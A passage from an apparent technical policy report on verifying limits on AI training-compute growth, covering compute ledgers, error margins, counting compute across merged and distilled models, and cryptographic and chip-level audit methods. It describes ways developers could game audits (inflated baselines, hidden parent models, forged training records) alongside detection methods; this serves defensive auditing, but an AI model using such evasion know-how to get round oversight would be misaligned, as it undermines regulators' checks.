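| Training run | 105.4 | 48.8% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
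| Inference | 86.4 | 40.0% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Idle | 10.8 | 5.0% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 13.4 | 6.2% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Total | 216.0 | 100% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The unexplained 6% is enough for a training run of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. A hidden run could reach 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation, or 3.8 × 10^25 with 8-bit training at 40% utilisation. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at the original settings, the auditor would have to reduce the unexplained share to about 3%.

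The explained hours also need evidence. The chips reported as idle could alone have trained a model above the EU threshold, so the auditor should ask for power readings that show they were idle. The developer could also hide a run of 10^25 FLOP by overstating its inference hours by about 9%.

The comparison works better in chip-hours than in FLOP. A chip can be busy at low utilisation, and a total in FLOP would make its hours look partly unused. Chip-hours are also easier to count, since they don't depend on an estimate of utilisation. The auditor can convert the unexplained hours to FLOP at the end, assuming the highest utilisation and the fastest number format the developer could plausibly have had.

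Under a limit on growth, the auditor also has to ask whether the missing hours belong to the declared run. Suppose the developer's largest run last year used 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes this year's cap 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared run is barely within the cap. If the missing hours went into the same model, its training used about 1.69 × 10^26 FLOP and the true growth factor was 1.78.

None of this reveals a cluster that the developer left out of the ledger altogether, since its chips are missing from the total too. Finding undeclared runs requires other evidence.

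### What OpenAI already records

At least one leading developer tracks how it divides its chips between models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports how new safety restrictions affected the company's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

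These percentages also give the relative sizes of the two groups. If a 17.2% rise in the other classes equals 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's allocation, the other classes must have had about 2.9 times as many chips. Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the total before the fall, and the total dropped by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* interprets this as compute moving rather than stopping, and OpenAI itself concludes that compute under new controls will flow into other uses. An auditor who saw only the Astra entries would have concluded that OpenAI had cut its training by more than half.

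OpenAI's data already contain several of the ledger's fields. The company can assign chips to a class of models and a particular week, and it knows something about what they were used for. For example, it reported that most of Astra's allocation between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This suggests that developers would not have to start measuring from nothing to keep a ledger.

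But the published figures contain much less than a ledger would. They cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they give percentage changes without chip-hours or total capacity. They also don't link the chips to particular checkpoints.

### How errors combine in a growth figure

The Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is meant to allow for difficulties such as estimating a run's compute before it finishes, and it seems reasonable for deciding whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. A growth figure is the ratio of two such estimates, so their errors can compound.

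If each estimate may be wrong by a fraction e, the limits on the true growth are:

lowest = reported growth × (1 − e) ÷ (1 + e)

highest = reported growth × (1 + e) ÷ (1 − e)

With e = 0.3, the multipliers are about 0.54 and 1.86. If reported growth is 1.58, true growth could be anywhere from 0.85 to 2.93. The developer may have reduced its compute by 15% or nearly tripled it, and both of its reports would still be within the margin.

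Random errors would rarely reach these extremes. For small independent errors, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 10% produce one of about 14%. But a developer under a ratio rule could deliberately pick a high estimate for last year and a low one for this year, so the auditor should take the worst case seriously.

An error that changes both years' compute by the same proportion doesn't affect the measured growth rate. For example, if a developer assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 36% in both years, it overstates each year's compute by 11% but still calculates growth correctly. An auditor should therefore insist on the same method for both years, as in emissions accounting. If the developer has a good reason to change methods, it should recalculate the earlier year with the new method, which is possible only if the ledger includes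 the original inputs.

Switching methods without recalculating the baseline can hide a good deal of growth. If one method gives results 1.4 times as high as the other, a developer can use the higher figure for its baseline and the lower one for its current model. The developer's compute could then grow by a factor of 2.2 while its reports show a factor of only 1.58.

When comparing the largest runs from two different years, calculating compute from the model has an advantage over the hardware method that Erben and colleagues prefer. A developer knows its parameter and token counts almost exactly, and the formula's simplifications affect similar models in similar ways, whereas the utilisation figure in the hardware method may change from year to year. The advantage shrinks if the developer switches to a different design or much longer training texts. The auditor still needs the hardware method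 to reconcile the ledger, because they can apply the model's formula only to runs they know about.

To be sure that true growth is no more than 10% above reported growth, a regulator needs both compute estimates to be accurate to within about 5%. The rule should also state who bears the remaining uncertainty. If the regulator requires the highest possible growth factor to stay within 1.58, a developer with a 5% margin of error could report a factor of up to 1.43. With a 30% margin, it could report at most 0.85, so its reported compute would have to fall. This would be harsh, but it would give developers a strong reason to measure accurately.

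### When the limit applies to capability

Checking a limit on capability means comparing test scores instead of FLOP, and the tests change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

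Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a correction to its statistical model. The correction reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, so it also changed the measured growth between them. If a new model's horizon fell by 20% while its predecessor's stayed the same, measured growth of 1.9 would drop to 1.52. A developer that seemed to have broken a 1.58 limit in February would have complied in April, without any change to either model.

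An auditor can apply a correction like this to an old model with only the new analysis and a record of which tasks the model passed and failed. METR publishes its raw data and code, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps results from the old and new task sets separate. If the tasks themselves change, the old model has to attempt the new ones, so somebody must have kept its weights and be able to run them.

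More changes of this kind are likely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set, so METR would need longer tasks to measure stronger models. An auditor can't avoid the problem by testing the new model on the old tasks, because a test that a model almost always passes can't measure well how far it has advanced.

The auditor should also keep the software that surrounded the old model during testing, including the tools it could use and the limits on its attempts. Otherwise, a better set of tools could be mistaken for growth in the model. Even if the auditor keeps all of this, the comparison may be too imprecise for a tight limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's uncertainty range was still 2.3 times its best estimate after the January revision.

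A capability limit therefore also requires the ledger's checkpoint field to point to a file that still exists. The developer would have to store each baseline model securely for as long as the rule might require a new comparison, even after withdrawing the model from customers.

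## Attributing compute across parent models

A limit on cumulative compute counts some of the parent models' compute toward a new model's total. The developer's ledger can identify the parent models, but someone still has to decide how much of their compute to count. The published rules differ so widely that the same model can total 5 × 10^24 FLOP under one rule and 10^26 FLOP under another.

Five invented models show where the rules part ways.

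| Model | How the developer made it | Compute of its own run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from random weights | 5 × 10^25 |
| B | Further training of A | 1 × 10^25 |
| C | Further training of A on different data | 2 × 10^25 |
| D | Average of the weights of B and C | Almost none |
| E | Trained from random weights on the outputs of D | 5 × 10^24 |

The size of the last run is a poor measure of the compute that went into D or E. Averaging two sets of a trillion weights to make D takes only a few trillion operations, a negligible amount, but D contains the results of 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training. E's own run was a tenth the size of A's, but E learned from a model trained with 16 times as much compute as that run used.

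### Counting a shared ancestor once or twice

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* gives a merged model the sum of its components' footprints. Model D merges B, which has a footprint of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and C, which has 7 × 10^25, so D gets 1.3 × 10^26, which is above a limit of 10^26. But this sum counts A's training run twice, because the footprints of B and C both include it. If the auditor counts that run once, D's total is 8 × 10^25 and D complies.

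Let w(m) be the compute of model m's own run, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be its parents. The two rules are then:

summing: F(m) = w(m) + F(p₁) + F(p₂) + …

counting once: U(m) = w(m) + the sum of w(a) over every distinct ancestor a

Summing counts an ancestor's compute once for every path from it to the final model. Two paths lead from A to D, one through B and one through C, so F(D) exceeds U(D) by A's 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

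Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once. They also discuss averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which is already common at the frontier and takes very little compute. Suppose A's developer averages ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first after 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the last after 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Summing their footprints gives 2.75 × 10^26 FLOP, although averaging did not make the run any larger.

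That overcount is harsh under a fixed ceiling, but it errs on the safe side. It creates a loophole under a ratio rule, because a developer could multiply its baseline by 5.5 by averaging some of last year's checkpoints, using almost no compute.

Counting shared compute once requires better records than summing each model's total. The auditor has to know that B and C both started from A, and if C branched off halfway through A's run, only the first half of that run is common to both. The ledger therefore needs a separate entry for each stretch of training between checkpoints that became parents. Tests on the weights may help when the entries are in doubt.

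Erben and colleagues propose a third rule for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models. They would count the largest compute figure among the components instead of adding the figures together. A model combining ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26 FLOP. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its components already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and they would return to adding if that happened.

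They add up the compute when a developer trains separate models for text and images and then joins them, but not when it keeps several models separate and sends each request to the most suitable one. B and C would count as 8 × 10^25 FLOP if averaged and 7 × 10^25 if combined as experts in one model. A developer near its cap could choose whichever technique has the lowest count, so a growth-rate limit would work better if it counted the compute of every distinct ancestor once, however the developer combined them.

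A limit on a developer's total yearly compute does not require attributing compute across parent models. Each run counts toward the year in which it took place, and adding a parent's compute to its descendant's would count it twice.

### Whether a student inherits from its teacher

The rules differ more on distillation than on merging. Under the 0.2 OOMs target, E's footprint is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because E started from random weights and the definition includes inherited compute only for models that start from or contain other models. The post describes its list of cases as incomplete, so a later version could add teacher models.

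The broadest rule appears in *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He defines a "compute causal graph" as all the computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. The graph covers training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another model produced any of the inputs, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back through earlier models. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

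A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute. Since the graph is a set, it includes A's run only once, and E's total is 8 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^24 = 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That still leaves out the compute used to run D as the teacher. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. If D has ten times as many active parameters as E and processes the same tokens, running D takes 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, times E's own training compute. This adds 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and brings E's total to 1.02 × 10^26. E would then be over a limit of 10^26 FLOP, even though D was well under it.

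Erben and colleagues also start from the position that compute counts, but they use two questions to decide what stays in:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create training material that depends on the current state of the model in training?

Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question matters a great deal for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The question matters little for Tülu 405B, a language model tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, because the whole tuning step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

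By these criteria, E's total depends on what kind of training data its teacher, D, produces. If D supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, Erben and colleagues count the compute D uses to produce them, which brings E's total to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If D writes finished text that any developer could reuse, they leave out that compute and E's total stays at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They don't count D's own training in either case, because nobody can measure how much of it contributes to E. They list distillation among the questions they haven't settled.

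The European Commission also excludes the training of a distillation teacher. It exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. If the data is private, the compute D used to generate it counts, so E's total is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer published D's outputs first, E's total would drop to 5 × 10^24, below the threshold. But publication would also give competitors the data, which probably deters most developers.

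The table compares the results. The Commission's figure for D is based on the assumption that A counts once, because the Commission's guidelines include the compute behind merged weights but don't cover shared ancestors.

| Rule | D (FLOP) | E (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run only | Almost none | 5 × 10^24 |
| The 0.2 OOMs/year target | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Keep the Future Human | 8 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
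| Erben and colleagues | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25 |
| European Commission | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25 |

Whether a teacher model's training compute should count toward its student's total depends on what the limit is for. If a ceiling applies to everyone, the teacher's training was also subject to it, and a small student is usually no more capable than its teacher. Counting the teacher's compute again in the student's total therefore seems excessive.

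The argument for counting a teacher model's compute is much stronger under a ratio rule. Suppose a company whose largest earlier model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP trains E on the outputs of another company's model, D. Its own compute has grown by a factor of only 1.25, but the company may have made the kind of jump the rule was meant to prevent. Including D's compute raises the factor to about 25.

### Modified models in European and Californian law

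The EU also compares a model's compute with its parent's, though not to limit growth. The Commission uses the comparison to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold for the modification at a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left the rules for general-purpose models running as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

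The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If outside companies made B and C, only the developer of C would become a provider, because it used compute equal to 40% of A's, while the developer of B used 20%.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. A counts as posing systemic risk, so without a figure for A, the developer of B would become a provider after all. A growth-rate limit could copy this feature, since it puts a company at a disadvantage when records it relies on are missing.

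The test would be a poor growth limit because it applies to each modification separately. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original's compute. Total compute would rise by 90%, but no company would have used more than a third of the original amount. A new provider also has to document only its own modification, so an auditor tracing the lineage would need records from every company in the chain.

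The compute counted toward California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Model C, at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, would become a frontier model if its developer added more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

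As both describe it, the Californian total doesn't depend on how large the modification is. On a literal reading, a company that fine-tuned another firm's 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have made a frontier model, even though it supplied just 2% of the compute. The same company would be far below the EU's one-third threshold. The California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year, according to National Law Review, so the rule for counting compute could change between the two years of a growth comparison.

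### Adjusting for better methods

All of these counts treat a FLOP used in 2023 as equal to one used in 2026, although better methods may have made the later one more productive. The 0.2 OOMs target corrects for this with a multiplier for major new methods. A method that cuts the compute needed for a given score to a third would have a multiplier of 3.

The correction becomes ambiguous when a model has parents. Suppose B's developer used such a method but A's developer did not. Applying the factor only to B's new training gives 5 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Following the post's wording and applying the factor to B's whole footprint gives 1.8 × 10^26. If A's developer had used the method too, A's footprint would already be 1.5 × 10^26, and multiplying again after B's training would give 4.8 × 10^26. To avoid multiplying A's compute twice, the factor should apply once, to the run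 that used the method.

AI companies have used adjusted totals of this kind, known as effective compute, to decide when to test their models again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised their policies. Like a growth-rate limit, these triggers compared a model with an earlier one, but a mistaken estimate would only have made a test happen too early or too late.

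A developer can also estimate effective compute from performance, by asking how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the model's score. This avoids tracing the model's parents, because the score already includes whatever the model gained from them. But the estimate depends on which tests the developer chooses, and it is open to the same revisions as any other capability measure.

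Aguirre would keep counting in plain FLOP and have an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. This would be easier for an auditor, since the dispute over how much a method helps would happen once, at the agency, rather than for every model. It works less well for a ratio rule. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, a permitted growth factor of 1.58 would have to fall to 0.53, and developers would have to train next year's models with about half of this year's compute.

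### Hard cases

**Data from many models.** A training set may contain text from dozens of models. If a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP learned from ten unrelated teachers of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, counting all of their compute toward the student would give it a total of more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of its own training. The regulator could instead count each teacher's compute in proportion to its share of the tokens, but that share is a poor measure of how much the student learned from it. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, with only about 2% more compute.

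Counting the compute that generated the data is more practical, because each teacher's operator can get the figure from an inference log. Erben and colleagues object that a rule shouldn't distinguish between developers that generate data themselves and those that buy it. A rule that treats both alike would require the seller to pass on the compute figure with the data.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. The model's files show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so a developer may know its parent's compute only roughly. If the parent took between 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor could use the higher figure when checking the descendant against this year's limit and the lower figure when the descendant becomes the baseline for next year's. Developers would then gain nothing by choosing a parent with poor records, but the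 rule would also penalize developers who had no way to find out more.

A regulator could reduce the unfairness by publishing one accepted compute figure for each widely used open-weight model. The same figure would then be used for every descendant in both years, and an error in it would distort the growth figure less than two separate guesses would.

A model that its developer updates continuously has no final training run. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider can't reset the count by renaming an update. But an auditor enforcing a growth limit still needs two totals to compare. If a model starts the year at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer adds 4 × 10^24 each month, no update increases the total by more than 5%. After twelve months, however, the total is 1.28 × 10^26, a growth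 factor of 1.6, which would exceed a limit of 1.58. The rule should therefore compare totals on fixed dates rather than compare each release with the one before.

The Commission doesn't count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used in an exploratory project that leads to a better training technique. It doesn't mention lessons that an AI system learns and applies by itself. Its general principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities should count suggests that compute used for this kind of AI research would count too.

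Aguirre's rule has a similar boundary. The compute for models that a developer trains and then discards on the basis of human judgment doesn't count toward the one it keeps. If an AI system made the choice, the discarded trials would count and could have changed the result. A thousand automated trials of 10^23 FLOP each would add 10^26 FLOP, more than the whole lineage of D. Counting them suits a limit meant to slow AI that improves AI. However, a developer might avoid counting them by having an employee merely approve the system's choice, so the auditor would need a record of what the employee decided.

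### Where to stop

A model's ancestry has no natural end, so without a cut-off, nearly every new model would inherit compute from nearly every earlier one. Model E learned from D, which descends from A, which learned from web pages that older models helped to write. Engineers may also have written the training software with an AI assistant, which has its own ancestors.

Aguirre stops counting wherever a human made a significant change to the input. This keeps ordinary human writing out of the count. However, "significant" would need a definition, and an auditor could rarely check how much an editor changed a text years ago.

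Another proposal would limit the size of a model's "compute graph", which counts all computation since September 2021, including that used for base models and for models that generated training data. A developer need not account for compute beyond the run itself if the run began from random numbers and from material that provably existed before that date. A date is much easier to check than a human contribution. However, the exemption would help few developers today, because most want their models to know about recent events.

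Erben and colleagues propose letting developers leave out of detailed tracking any operations that together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They had thresholds in mind, where differences of a factor of ten matter. Under a growth limit, a developer could report a growth factor of 1.58 when the true figure was 1.58 ÷ 0.8, or 1.98. B's further training of A is 17% of B's total, so it could be left out of the count entirely.

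The cut-off that includes the most ancestors is the safest choice for a ceiling, but under a ratio rule it can hide growth. Suppose a developer's largest run rises from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to 6 × 10^25, a factor of 3. If the developer used the same AI assistant in both years, and counting it adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP to each year, the totals become 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26, so measured growth falls to a factor of 1.4 and the developer complies.

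Inheritance also changes what a developer gains by lying about parents. With a baseline of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a growth factor of 1.58, the cap is about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that builds on D can add only 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP of new training, while one that starts from random weights can use the full cap. The developer therefore has a reason to hide the parent of this year's model. It also has a reason to invent a parent for last year's model, because the added compute would raise the baseline and therefore the cap.

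A ratio rule would probably work best if it counted parents whose weights went into the model and the compute that generated private training data, using the same boundary for both years. Teachers from other companies are the difficult exception, because leaving them out would allow the jump that E's developer made. The ledger should name every known parent and teacher, even those the current rule excludes, in case a regulator later moves the boundary.

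## Locking training records and re-checking them later

When an auditor compares two years, the older ledger entries describe work that ended long ago, and the developer may by then want to change them. Cryptography can show, with little computation, whether anyone has done so. Checking whether the entries were accurate to begin with is harder and usually requires rerunning part of the training.

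### Fingerprinting a training run

A hash function turns a file into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is 32 bytes whether the file is one sentence or a checkpoint of several terabytes. Changing a single character in the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

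A developer can use fingerprints to lock its records while a run is under way:

1. Fingerprint each checkpoint, each list of data batches in the order the model sees them, and each version of the code and its settings.
2. Add these fingerprints to a log, next to the ledger entry for the run.
3. Chain the log, so that each new line includes a fingerprint of everything before it.
4. Send the newest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a regulator, which records the date of arrival.

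For each log entry eₙ, the developer deposits Lₙ = hash(Lₙ₋₁, eₙ) with an outside party. Altering entry 40 changes L₄₀ and every later value, so they no longer match the deposited ones. This makes the log append-only, meaning the developer can add entries but can't secretly change old ones.

Each deposit is a commitment and need not reveal anything about the model. However, a competitor could guess a short entry, such as a compute figure rounded to two digits, by fingerprinting every possible value and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it.

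A Merkle tree lets an auditor later verify one checkpoint without receiving the whole log. The developer fingerprints each checkpoint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. After depositing the root, the developer can prove that a checkpoint is one of the 1,024 it covers by supplying that checkpoint and ten fingerprints from the tree.

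### What a deposit proves

A matching deposit proves that the record existed on that date and that nobody has changed it since. This rules out the easiest way to raise a baseline, which is to rewrite last year's figures when this year's cap turns out to be tight. It doesn't prove that the record was true, because a developer can also deposit the fingerprint of a false record. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a run that the developer never entered leaves no gap in the chain.

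A developer could also deposit conflicting logs, such as one in which its largest run took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and another in which the same run took 1.58 × 10^26. A year later it could produce whichever was more useful, and either would match its deposit. The outside party must therefore limit each developer to one log and check that every new deposit continues the previous one.

A single deposit on 31 December shows only that the record existed by then, and the developer could have spent months inventing it. If the developer instead deposits its data list and settings before training starts, and a checkpoint fingerprint every hour afterwards, it would have to invent any false history while training runs.

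### Evidence from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips themselves should record some of the evidence. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it briefly and copies the model weights in its memory. It keeps a fingerprint of this snapshot on the chip, or signs the fingerprint and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
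2. For each run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, confirming their serial numbers, looking for signs of tampering and reading the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
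5. The verifier tests whether the transcript could really have led to those weights, and whether the run obeyed the rules.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a snapshot contains only part of it. That part is enough to identify the run, because two different runs would almost never produce the same millions of numbers. Random timing keeps a developer from loading other weights just before a snapshot.

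The verifier has to inspect enough chips to be fairly sure of finding one that took part in any large run. Let R be the run's compute in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and T the length of the run in days. The run then needs at least R ÷ (a × T) chips. If the developer owns N chips, each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and the verifier draws a new sample every m days, the chance that an inspected chip holds a snapshot from the run is about

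q = R ÷ (a × T × N) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

To find such a chip with probability p, the number of chips the verifier must inspect in each period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (m ÷ T)

In one of Shavit's examples, a developer with 100,000 H100s carries out a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 314 chips for a year at 10^15 operations a second per chip. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a new sample every 30 days, q is about 0.003. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 63 inspections every 30 days, or 771 a year. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections a year would be enough, because a larger run leaves snapshots on more chips.

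These figures are too optimistic for a growth limit. A snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's numbers therefore apply only to a run that reaches at least twice the limit. To catch a run that exceeds its limit by 10%, the verifier needs a snapshot from after the run crossed the limit. That would take about ten times as many inspections, or roughly 7,700 a year in the example.

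Snapshots would be especially useful for checking a baseline. At Shavit's rate, a run on 48,800 chips for 90 days would produce about 440,000 snapshots. A developer that later exaggerated the number of chips or the length of the run would have no snapshots to support the excess, and couldn't fabricate them if the chips had sent fingerprints of the real snapshots to an outside server during the run.

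The scheme is a design with several unsolved parts. Many chips already in use lack the security hardware it needs. Data centres also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware can't easily detect which jobs involve model weights. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from logging. The transcript test in the last step also remained an open problem, although researchers had tried to solve a version of it.

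### Re-running short segments

An auditor could check a training record by repeating the whole run and comparing the results, but this would take as much computation as the original run, and even an honest developer would probably fail the test. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers twice with the same data, data order and starting weights. For one classifier, the two sets of final weights were 96% as far apart as those of two independently trained models.

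The cause is rounding error, which varies because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. The resulting differences are slight at first but grow over thousands of training steps (updates of the weights). When Jia and colleagues repeated one step at a time, starting each from a saved checkpoint, the distance was only about 0.001.

Proof-of-learning, a method from Jia and colleagues, re-checks short segments of a training run. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with a list of the data in each batch, a fingerprint of that data, and the training settings. An auditor measures the distance between consecutive checkpoints and picks the largest jumps. For each one, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps, and accepts the segment if the result is within a set tolerance of the next recorded checkpoint. Jia and colleagues chose the largest jumps because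 real training usually moves the weights in small steps, so a break in a forged record should appear as a large jump.

The auditor also has to check where the run started. A developer who passed off a trained model as random starting weights could hide all the compute used to train it. A statistical test for randomness detected this after very little training. The smaller of two classifiers failed the test after an average of seven training steps and the larger after one, when both were barely better than guessing.

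If a model started from a parent's weights, Jia and colleagues require a verified record for the parent too, and so on back to random weights. They call this a chain of trust. Every record in the chain must pass, so if each honest record independently passes 98% of the time, an honest chain of five passes only about 90% of the time.

An auditor can detect an inflated baseline by re-running a small random sample of training segments. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reports 1.58 × 10^26, so that 24% of the claimed run never took place. If it invented whole segments to fill the gap, the chance that a sample of n segments includes at least one invented segment is 1 − 0.76^n, which reaches 99% with 17 segments. For a 90-day run on 48,800 H100s with hourly checkpoints, 17 segments are 0.8% of the work, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat them in about five weeks.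 Smaller falsehoods require much larger samples. If only 1% of the segments were false, the auditor would need to repeat 230 of them, more than a tenth of the run, for a 90% chance of including a false one.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that successfully reproducing a recorded computation shows only that the computation is plausible, and that more than one checkpoint can fall within the tolerance allowed for a match.

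### Forgeries and repairs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers then found forgeries that required less work. Some relied on choosing convenient starting weights, and others on adapting or reordering the data so that the recorded steps produced the result the forger wanted.

The original method was also designed to protect a model's owner against a thief who has the finished weights and wants to claim them without paying for the training. Under a limit on AI development, the suspect is instead the company that trained the model. Shavit notes that this company has the true transcript to work from and might spend more on a false one than it spent on the original training.

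Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, repair part of this by taking away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer fingerprints every item of training data, d₁ to dₙ, and combines the results with a random number r to get a seed:

seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order. The developer has to fix the data before it can know what weights the model will have at a given point in training, so it can't adapt the data to those weights.

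Choi and colleagues also found a test that is cheap enough to run on every segment. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage gradually fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the transcript is honest, memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. They observed this in GPT-2, a small language model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, where the pattern was clearer at larger sizes. With 1% of the data as a sample, their new tests would cost about 1.3% of the original training compute.

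The test is suited to auditing a baseline because it can detect training that a developer claims but didn't do. To estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped, the auditor first measures the memorisation jumps for unseen text and finds the level below which 10% of them fall. The auditor then finds the share of the claimed training data that is below the same level and divides it by 10%, which gives an approximate upper limit on the skipped fraction. If 2% of the claimed data is below the level, the developer skipped at most about 20%. The method separated honest segments from dishonest ones even when the developer had skipped only 5% of the data.

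It can't detect the opposite lie, in which a developer understates this year's compute by training on extra data and leaving it off the list, because the auditor would have nothing to test. Re-running a segment that contains the extra data does reveal it. Choi and colleagues could tell when a segment contained 5% extra data from a different source, in this case code from GitHub. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would probably escape notice, since the auditor might never re-run them.

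That gap is less serious for a limit on compute. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments, and adding 50% more data to one of them would increase the run's compute by less than 3%. Doubling the run's compute would require additions to many segments, and a random sample of segments would probably include one of those.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because the model produces much of its training data during training. The developer therefore can't fingerprint all the data in advance, and the seed offers no protection. OpenAI already reports its reinforcement learning compute separately, so an auditor could hardly treat it as a minor exception. A developer could still deposit a fingerprint of each batch of the model's answers before training on it, and an auditor could repeat some of the updates. This would establish the order of events but leave the developer more freedom to choose convenient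 data than the seed method does.

### Getting the same result on different chips

A tolerance wide enough to allow for ordinary rounding errors can also let a forged record pass. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove the need for a tolerance by making the auditor's result match the developer's exactly, even on a different type of chip.

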